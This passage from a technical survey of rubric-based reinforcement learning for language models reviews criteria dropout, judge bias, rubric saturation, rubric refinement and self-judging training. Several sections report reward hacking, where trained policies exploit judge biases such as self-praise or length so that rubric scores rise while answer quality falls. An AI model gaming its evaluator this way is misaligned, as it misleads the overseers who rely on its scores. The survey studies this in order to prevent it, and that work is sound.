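Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose an answer scores 5 points above its group's average, and each criterion has an even chance of being dropped. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it is 5 points half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the lead comes from ten criteria worth half a point each, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only about 0.8. Answers that are better in many ways therefore get a steadier signal than answers that rely on one criterion. Yang and colleagues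 offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers to other benchmarks' questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Averages over steps 400 to 600 show what dropout changed for this model:

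| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, criteria wrongly credited | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science, stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, criteria wrongly credited | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. Dropout mainly slowed the later decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of the full rubric.

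Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so a near-copy of a dropped criterion can still reward the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together. In their comparisons, this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine may be partly noise. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, while the run without dropout scored 23.2%. The two dropout runs therefore differed by about as much as the better one beat the run without dropout.

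Dropout also cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If none of a rubric's 30 criteria penalizes a false statement, no subset of 15 will either. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the same point about fixes applied during training, and instead repairs the rubric before training starts. Yang and colleagues' experiments could not fully reveal this limit because they also measured quality with a rubric score, although it came from other rubrics and a better judge.

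### Are the judges without a rubric right?

The claim that quality fell depends on judges with their own biases. They may score long answers lower, and rubric training makes answers much longer.

The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. GPT-5.4 tended to favor an answer for its position, but the panel judged the answers in both orders when it had no rubric, which should largely cancel this bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports larger differences between models when the extra length is filler. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored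 the shorter ones.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) give the strongest support for the objection in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They took pairs of answers with a known better one, padded the better one, and told the judges to ignore length. All five of their 2026 language-model judges changed their verdicts at least 5 percentage points more often than chance, which was the threshold for counting as biased. Judges like these could reject a trained policy's answer for its padding even when its content is better.

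"Without a rubric" is also a slight exaggeration, because the panel's instructions for the second kind of judgment defined five general qualities, including conciseness and relevance. The judges had to count false claims and rate a short, fully accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. An answer three times as long with the same share of false claims therefore gets a lower rating for correctness. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but other instructions would have produced a smaller decline.

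An evaluator's biases can also hide a decline in quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a training judge, for example by adding a bonus for self-praising answers. The policy trained with this bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while a policy trained without it scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the biases that the policy had learned to exploit.

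In medicine, several kinds of evidence suggest that training made the answers worse. The panel preferred the untrained model. The two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also preferred it when they saw no rubric, in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner. The trained model also scored lower on criteria that physicians had written. Limiting its answers to half the length did not restore the score, so a dislike of long text probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

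In science, the same two judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs with a clear winner. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and the judges apparently weighed these two qualities differently. In creative writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy. Rubric training therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and whether it did in science depends on how much completeness matters relative to repetition.

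The most useful next experiment would be to have physicians or scientists compare whole answers from before and after training. None of these studies did this. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts, but only on individual criteria.

### Outscoring the authors

Physicians' answers earn less than half of the points on HealthBench Professional, so a policy has plenty of room to outscore them. The medical training runs suggest how it might do so without giving better advice. Suppose a physician's reply meets 40% of the criteria and contains no errors, while a policy's reply meets 55% and contains two false statements that no criterion covers. The policy scores higher, but a patient may be better off with the physician's reply.

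Something similar happened on HealthBench itself, where the rubric score rose but judged overall quality did not. Under the physicians' rubrics, the policy trained with the strong judge improved from about 21% to 31%. Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel models then compared its HealthBench answers with the untrained model's, both with and without the rubrics. On prompts where both methods produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained policy 68% of the time with the rubrics, but the untrained model 57% of the time without them. The average overall rating without the rubrics fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, a much smaller decline than on the training collection's prompts.

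In Go, a program that wins more games is better at Go, because winning is the whole task. A rubric score covers only what its authors thought to write down, so a policy can outscore them on the rubric without being better at the task. Showing that it is better would require experts who don't have the rubric to compare whole answers and prefer the policy's. Physicians made this kind of comparison when they rated ChatGPT's replies above their colleagues'.

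## Telling excellent answers from good ones

In the medical and science runs of the last section, quality fell while the policy still had many criteria left to meet. A different problem arises once a policy meets nearly all of them. The rubric is then saturated and gives all the policy's answers the same score, even though they may differ in quality.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage $(R_i-\bar R)/\sigma$, where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ the group's average and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. When the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, the numerator is

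$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $j$, and $\bar c_j$ is the share of the group's answers that meet it. If every answer meets criterion $j$, then $c_{ij}$ and $\bar c_j$ are both 1 and the criterion drops out of the sum. It also drops out if no answer meets it. *RuACT* (2026) points out that changing the criterion's weight can't bring it back, because the weight multiplies zero. If all the criteria drop out, every advantage is zero.

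Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the policy writes eight answers to each prompt:

| Stage of training | Criteria met by the eight answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Early | one meets 5, six meet 6, one meets 7 | −2, 0 and +2 |
| Late | one meets 9, seven meet 10 | −2.65 and +0.38 |
| Saturated | all eight meet 10 | 0 for all |

Dividing by $\sigma$ keeps the signal strong until the scores are identical, which makes late training sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If all eight answers deserve full marks but the judge gets one verdict in a hundred wrong, then with 80 verdicts per group, about 55% of groups contain at least one error. When there is exactly one, the misjudged answer gets an advantage of −2.65, as if it really were worse. Random errors should roughly cancel out over many groups, but consistent ones train the policy to match the judge's biases.

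Saturation and the imitation ceiling can both stop a policy from improving, but behavior cloning also pulls a policy that has passed the expert back toward the expert's level. If experts' answers have six good qualities and the policy's have nine, further cloning makes answers with six more probable. A saturated rubric gives all full-score answers the same reward, so it doesn't favor one over another, and a policy that has passed the expert can stay there. Many developers also penalize drift from the starting model, but that penalty doesn't depend on the expert.

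Groups in which every answer gets the same score are fairly common. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports such ties in 24.5% of 32,653 groups of eight answers during training on mathematics, code and general tasks. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the ties almost always came from success rather than failure. The method revises its rubrics during training, and a small judge gave each answer one overall score, so other setups may produce more or fewer ties.

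Individual criteria stop distinguishing between answers much sooner than whole rubrics do. *RuACT* tracked a 4-billion-parameter model as it trained on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. All eight answers met a given criterion in 35.7% of cases, and none did in another 25.2%, so about three in five criteria contributed nothing to a typical update.

The two kinds of inactive criterion need different remedies. Adding an unmet criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%, so the model could meet it but rarely did so unprompted. Where all answers already met a criterion, a separate language model that scored them more finely found differences in quality in 71% of cases, though no expert confirmed these differences. *RuACT* splits such criteria into narrower ones that share the original weight. This change alone gave a HealthBench score of 38.8,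 compared with 37.6 for ordinary GRPO.

### Errors among the best answers cost the most

A rubric can't capture every difference, so it helps to know which ones matter most for training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical answer. They rank the starting policy's possible answers by true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an answer at 0.9 is better than 90% of the others. An imperfect scorer puts these answers in a different order. Training then maximizes the score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so its average true quality is

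$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with score $u$. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth gets 63% of it and the entire bottom half gets less than 1%.

A perfect scorer produces an average quality of 0.900. Reversing the scorer's ranking of the worse half of the answers lowers the average only to 0.898, while reversing its ranking of the better half instead lowers it to 0.595. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a scorer can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly, even if it misjudges most of the rest.

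The theorem covers scorers that put answers in the wrong order, but the same reasoning extends to ties. Suppose a rubric gives full marks to every answer in the best tenth. Under very strong optimization, the policy writes only answers from that tenth, with an average quality of 0.95. If the scorer reversed the order within the tenth, the policy would end up at 0.90. Ranking the best answers wrongly therefore does more harm than scoring them equally, which only misses a possible improvement. The formula only reweights answers that the starting policy could already write, so it doesn't cover new abilities.

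### Refining a rubric with strong answers

Rubric writers need to see excellent answers to write criteria that distinguish them from good ones, and a weak policy rarely produces them. Stronger models can supply them, but they also write in a recognizable style. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on medical answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy scored 28.0 on HealthBench, compared with 30.4 when the reward model was trained on answers like the policy's own. The Gemini-trained reward model had probably learned superficial features. A rubric should be less vulnerable because it rewards only what its criteria name.

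The procedure starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. A judge uses this rubric to score a pool of answers and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes these two and adds or rewrites criteria accordingly. These steps repeat with the new rubric, so each round compares the two answers that the current rubric rates highest.

In one example, a girl had chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a blood clot in the large vein behind the eyes, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics. Each scored 18 out of 20, but only one said she needed an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion for the scan to the rubric and made several smaller changes, after which the two answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

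Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's medical answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base, and the researchers also tested the policies on two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics:

| Training | Medical win rate | HealthBench | PRBench (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 17.2 | 17.4 |
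| Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 25.8% | 30.0 | 22.2 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 leading models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 30.2 |

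In medicine, rubrics written in advance did no better than copying Gemini's answers. Rubrics refined by comparing Gemini's answers did better than copying them, so the comparisons added something that imitation did not. Comparing answers from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped little or not at all. The gain from further rounds of refinement is harder to interpret because more rounds also make the rubrics longer. Zhang and colleagues do not report Gemini's own scores on these tests, so the policy may still be well below the models whose answers shaped its rubrics.

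Refining the rubrics also delayed over-optimization. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly on both the win rate and the benchmarks. Policies trained on rubrics refined repeatedly with varied answers also declined, but much later.

The refined rubrics were still far from accurate at comparing strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on up to 49.2% of pairs, counting ties as wrong, compared with 40.3% for the initial rubrics. On pairs of weak answers, agreement rose from 66.2% to as much as 69.8% after refinement. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the preferred answers. This was a deliberate choice that avoids differences between two models' preferences, but it also means that the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark scores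 are more independent, but the medical runs showed that even a higher HealthBench score doesn't guarantee a better answer.

### Making the criteria harder

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts. Several experiments in the previous section took their training rubrics from this collection. The paper uses the term "supervision ceiling" for what happens when criteria are so coarse that a plausible answer scores as well as an excellent one. This ceiling comes from the scoring, not from the expert, and harder criteria can raise it.

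In the first of their pipeline's three stages, a language model writes criteria from a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The second stage merges criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so that one model's blind spots matter less. In the third, a model reads two of the highest-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that the better one should pass and the other should fail. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement that the code handle a particular edge case efficiently. Even Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, so most policies have room to improve.

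Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two steps. They first fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-5.1, keeping the best of six for each prompt, and then applied reinforcement learning with the rubrics:

| Model | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 22.8 |
| After fine-tuning on selected answers | 44.4 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 66.2 |
| After both | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-14B as released, without extended reasoning | 46.7 |
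| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 |

A model with 14 billion parameters thus outscored GPT-5 and, by 20 points, one of the models that helped write its rubrics. A policy can evidently outscore its rubric's author on this kind of benchmark. But its score may partly reflect long, complete answers, which RubricHub's medical rubrics encouraged, as the last section showed. Li and colleagues also left out criteria that penalize faults, because including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. GPT-5's 67.2 is apparently not adjusted for length either, since OpenAI's adjusted figure is 57.7.

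The harder criteria account for only a small part of the gain. Reinforcement learning with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without the pipeline already brought the model to 60.9. The principles and reference answers raised this to 63.8, merging several models' criteria raised it to 65.0, and the comparison of top answers added the last 1.2 points. On LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark, the comparison helped more, raising the score from 75.6 to 79.5. The comparison may help more as the policy improves, because fine distinctions matter less when a policy still misses basic points.

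### Drawing criteria from the policy's own answers

Both of these methods finish the rubric before training starts, so its writer never sees what the policy does later. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria at every training step. They start from human-written rubrics, including 1,864 for questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, averaging 18 criteria each. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from either the starting model or the policy one step before. It turns differences that the rubric misses into new criteria, about eight in all after duplicates are removed. These count toward the reward for the same answers.

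Suppose a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, but one adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Someone who reads them side by side can see that only the first addition helps, and can write a criterion that rewards it.

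Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Let $g$ be the training update under the true reward and $\hat g$ the update under the rubric. Then

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{j\,\text{missing}}|w_j|$$

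The less weight the missing criteria carry, the closer training comes to optimizing the true reward. This bound applies only if every criterion o3-mini adds belongs to the true reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric, separately on expert and general prompts. The first two columns below come from the expert runs. The third comes from the general runs and uses AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares whole answers with those of a reference model:

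| Criteria used in training | Expert questions, human rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.6 | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Written by o3-mini in advance | 37.1 | 36.6% | 39.5% |
| Written by people in advance | 39.2 | 36.2% | 46.4% |
| People's, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6% | 48.1% |
| People's, plus comparisons with the starting model | 41.4 | 37.6% | 54.0% |
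| People's, plus comparisons with the previous step | 41.5 | 38.1% | 55.0% |

The first column is the most interesting because its test rubrics contain only human criteria. Training on o3-mini's additions improved the score on criteria that people had written for other questions, so the additions did more than pull the policy toward o3-mini's own criteria. The gain is modest, though, and on GPQA the best method beats human rubrics alone by about four questions. Controlling for length shrinks the AlpacaEval gain from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. On all three tests, comparing two answers worked better than examining one, although the difference was tiny on the expert questions.

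Adding criteria indefinitely would make rubrics unwieldy, so *RARE* replaces some of them. When all eight of the policy's answers get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares the answers and proposes a substitute, leaving the other criteria unchanged. On video scripts, the substitutes created new score differences in 78% of cases. About a quarter of the useful substitutes that the researchers tracked into the next pass over the data had become saturated too, so a method like this has to keep replacing criteria.

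The substitute criteria worked best when they targeted a flaw in the current answers. On a 100-point scale, policies averaged 72.0 with fixed rubrics, 74.0 when the substitutes described desirable qualities and 75.8 when they described flaws. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. By majority vote, they preferred the flaw-based policy's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy's in 13. Experts find flaws hardest to predict, so reading the answers before writing criteria should help most with criteria that describe flaws.

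Changing the rubric does not necessarily help. When the researchers adapted two earlier rubric-updating methods to the same task, both did slightly worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics. How a method chooses criteria seems to matter more than how often it changes them.

### Recognition instead of foresight

In all these methods, the rubric's writer compares two strong answers and says which is better and why, so they have less need to predict what an excellent answer would contain. If both answers have every quality the rubric lists, but only one has a quality it leaves out, like the eleventh in the opening example, the comparison can reveal that quality. The writer then adds it to the rubric, training makes it common, and the next comparison starts from better answers.

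Repeating this process enough times could produce a policy whose answers are well beyond anything the rubric's author would have written. As in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the standard rises as the policy improves. But the rules of Go determine who wins a game of self-play, whereas each new criterion here depends on somebody's preference. According to the theorem in *Chasing the Tail*, mistaken preferences do the most harm when they are among the best answers. A comparison also can't reveal a quality that neither answer has, so the policy or another model must first happen to produce an answer that has it.

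In mathematics, a developer can check new criteria against correct final answers. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has a model write criteria for reasoning and counts a criterion as valid only if some answers fail it and meeting it correlates with a correct final answer. Open-ended tasks lack this check. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* rewards its rubric writer for widening score differences in the direction the old rubric indicated. When the old scores were nearly equal, that direction may have been little more than noise, which the new rubric would amplify.

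### Can experts do it with answers better than their own?

Language models wrote nearly all the new criteria in these experiments. Even Rezaei and colleagues, who started with human rubrics, used o3-mini for the comparisons. The results therefore show that a model's ability to recognize good answers can improve a policy, but they don't show that an expert's ability can.

There is some evidence that experts can tell excellent answers from good ones. The physicians on OpenAI's panel preferred a model's replies to their colleagues', but they rated broad qualities and did not have to write criteria that a judge could use to tell two excellent replies apart.

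The criteria drift that comes from reading a model's answers can lower a standard as well as refine it. Two of the practitioners Shankar and colleagues observed had required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that fell short, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns.

Szymanski and colleagues found a related effect when experts, ordinary users and language models wrote criteria after reading outputs. All three wrote criteria about features that were already there. The experts also added criteria in response to errors, but the language models did not. The researchers warn that relying on models alone at this stage could build an output's mistakes into the criteria. The models tested are now old, but the finding is a reason to keep experts involved in the comparisons.

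Several projects bring in experts after the answers have been written. In *APTER* (2026), experts examine cases where they disagree with the judge and decide whether the answer, the judge, the rubric or the underlying criteria are at fault. They can then revise the criteria between training runs. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) requires less work from experts, because a model infers the criteria from their written comments on texts. After refinement, the inferred rubrics covered more of what experts' own rubrics contained, but in some fields they also included more inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement improved in four of six fields.

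Experts can still write criteria that leading models fail. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports five clinical tasks with clinician-written rubrics, on which three leading models averaged between 0.09 and 0.57. The researchers kept only tasks with an average below 0.60, so the scores don't show how often clinicians succeed in writing such rubrics. Experts can also find what is missing from a poor answer more easily than they can choose between two answers that are both better than their own.

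None of these studies tests that harder skill. A direct test would give physicians pairs of tied answers, like the two that each scored 18 out of 20, and ask which is better and why. Their reasons would become criteria for further training, and other physicians would then compare the new policy's answers with the old one's. Even without training, the physicians' initial choices would show how often they agree on the better answer. If they mostly agree, their judgment can still improve the policy. If they agree no more often than chance, criteria from such comparisons would mostly add noise, and the policy would have reached the limit of what these experts can recognize, which may be well above what they can write.

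## A model that judges its own fiction

Few researchers have measured how much better experts are at recognizing good answers than at writing them. This gap is easier to measure in a language model, which can write and judge thousands of answers. Motwani and colleagues measured it in short fiction, which has no answer key, and then trained a model on its own judgments.

### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the expected quality of the story a model picks from $N$ it wrote, minus the expected quality of a single story. The model compares every pair and picks the story that wins most often.

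Motwani and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, to judge the stories. The story a model picked beat a single draw more than half the time, even when the model chose between only two stories. The win rate rose steadily with $N$ and was higher for the larger model at every $N$.

Any judge with some skill should do better with more stories to choose from, so the growth with $N$ is unsurprising. The growth with model size is more interesting but ambiguous, because a larger model may judge better or may write stories that differ more in quality. GPT-5.2 is also a language model, and if it shares preferences with Qwen3 that human readers lack, the measured gap is too large.

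For two stories, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is a product of two factors:

$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the stories, and $q$ is the probability that the judge prefers the better one. The first factor, $\mu$, is how much the stories differ in quality on average. The second, $\nu$, is how much better than chance the judge is at picking the better story, with more weight on pairs that differ a lot.

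For example, suppose half of a model's stories have quality 0.6 and half have quality 0.4, so the average is 0.5. Two stories differ half the time, by 0.2, so $\mu$ is 0.1. If the judge picks the better story in three out of four unequal pairs, $\nu$ is 0.25, the gap is 0.025, and the picked story averages 0.525. With a perfect judge, the picked story would average 0.55 from two stories and about 0.59 from four, but never more than 0.6, because the model writes nothing better.

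### Training on the model's own judgments

Rubric Curriculum RL trains a model without human-written answers, human preferences or a stronger model. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair under a single criterion, such as whether the characters' actions have believable motives. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories it beats.

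Motwani and colleagues specified 13 criteria by hand, all of them property criteria, and used the same list for every prompt. They started training with one criterion, on following the prompt, and added a new one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

Comparing stories in pairs avoids the saturation of absolute scores. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the policy can't push every story's score to the maximum. But the judge has to pick a winner even when two stories are equally good, and those verdicts are mostly noise.

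Judging one criterion at a time gives clearer information about each. If a single verdict weighed 13 criteria equally, a difference in originality would count for only a thirteenth of the comparison. Motwani and colleagues calculate that such a verdict carries roughly $1/13^2$, or 1/169, as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone, as long as neither verdict is close to certain.

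The stages are a defense against reward hacking. When the researchers trained models on one criterion each for 200 steps, each model kept improving on its criterion, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The researchers therefore introduced each new criterion at about the point where training on the previous one starts to make the stories worse.

### What the training achieved

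Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the starting model with 4 billion parameters and one from the trained version, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. They showed no significant preference for longer stories. This is the best evidence that the training improved the fiction by human standards and did not just raise the scores language models gave it.

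For comparison, Motwani and colleagues trained the same model with a fixed rubric that gave each story an absolute score. Over five runs, its win rate against the starting model leveled off early, at roughly 55% to 65%. Rubric Curriculum RL was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. The fixed-rubric reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate did not improve consistently. The model trained on the fixed rubric wrote more repetitive stories than the starting model, and some contained stray non-English characters.

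The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately. GPT-5.2 compared each trained model's stories with the starting model's on FictionBench, a set of story prompts:

| Training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores, criteria dropped at random | 65.7% |
| Criteria in stages, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
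| Criteria in stages, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |
| The same, with the criteria in three random orders | 73.9%, 79.6%, 81.0% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing pairs. On FictionBench, stages without comparisons didn't help, and stages with them added only about four points. That difference could be chance, because a run covers 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times. The planned order of the criteria, from basic craft to originality, did no better than random orders.

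Other judges also preferred the trained model, though less strongly. On another writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories over the starting model's in 59.2% of comparisons. But when Opus scored stories one at a time, the trained model got 40.0 and the starting model 40.8.

Motwani and colleagues then applied the method to health questions, using 13 general criteria such as factual correctness and recognizing emergencies. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on all of HealthBench and on the subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed:

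| Training | All of HealthBench | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| HealthBench's own rubric for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| General criteria in stages, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| General criteria in stages, pairwise comparisons | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Here most of the gain came from the stages, and pairwise comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score many medical criteria reliably without a second answer to compare. A judge can more easily decide whether an answer lists a drug's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot.

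Surprisingly, 13 general criteria did better than a separate rubric for each question, but the researchers drew those criteria partly from HealthBench's rubrics, so the training rewarded much of what the test measures. No physicians compared whole answers, and the earlier medical runs showed that HealthBench scores can rise while judged quality falls.

### How a policy can pass its own judge

The judge is a copy of the starting model, so it would write no better than the policy did before training. It can still guide the policy past that level because it only has to rank stories slightly better than chance. Motwani and colleagues show this for an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each story by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta R}$. Here $R$ is the story's chance of beating another story by the same policy, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For small steps, the average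 quality rises by about

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\text{Gap}$$

In the example above, a step with $\eta = 1$ raises the average quality by about 0.0125 and increases how often the policy writes the better kind of story from 50% to 56%. After ten such steps, it does so 92% of the time, and its average quality is 0.585. The judge is still right about only three in four unequal pairs, and if asked for a story, it would write the better kind only half the time. The policy improved by accumulating many verdicts that were right more often than wrong.

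The example stops at 0.6 because it has only two kinds of story. A real policy can go further because making good features common also makes new combinations of them likely. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model had clearly surpassed its judge, but not the next larger model. It won 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12.1% before training. Its win rate against the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 1.8% to 27.9%.

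The formula for the gap also shows when this improvement should end. If the policy's stories stop differing in quality, $\mu$ falls to zero and the judge has no better story to pick. In the example, the gap shrinks from 0.025 to 0.007 over the ten steps for this reason. If the stories still differ but the judge can't detect the differences, $\nu$ falls to zero. If the policy finds stories that the judge wrongly prefers, $\nu$ becomes negative and further training makes the stories worse.

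Pairwise comparisons and new criteria can delay the point at which the policy loses variety and exploits the judge's mistakes. A new criterion may also direct the judge to differences it had overlooked, but a frozen judge's underlying ability never improves. Motwani and colleagues report the gap only for their starting models, so we don't know which limit their policy would have reached first.

Tasks with known answers allow a direct comparison between self-judgment and a true verifier. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a model's own verdicts mainly made it more confident in solutions it could already reach. Training with correct answers worked better, especially on open-ended problems, where the model struggled to tell plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning. A model can therefore be better at judging solutions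 than at producing them, and its judgment can still be a poor substitute for a good evaluator.

### Is the knowledge in the judge or in the rubric?

The fiction experiments don't separate the judge's contribution from that of the criteria. The model made all the comparisons, but people decided that it should look for believable motives, subtle themes and about ten other qualities. An experiment could separate them by keeping the same judge and changing who writes the criteria.

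*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair. The researchers kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators experienced in evaluating language models then wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, usually four to six, without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

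Each judge then had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human-written one. Random guessing would be right half the time:

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
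| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Every judge was 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written criteria than with criteria it had written itself. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed near 57% however many rubrics it generated for a request, but reached 75.4% with two of the human criteria.

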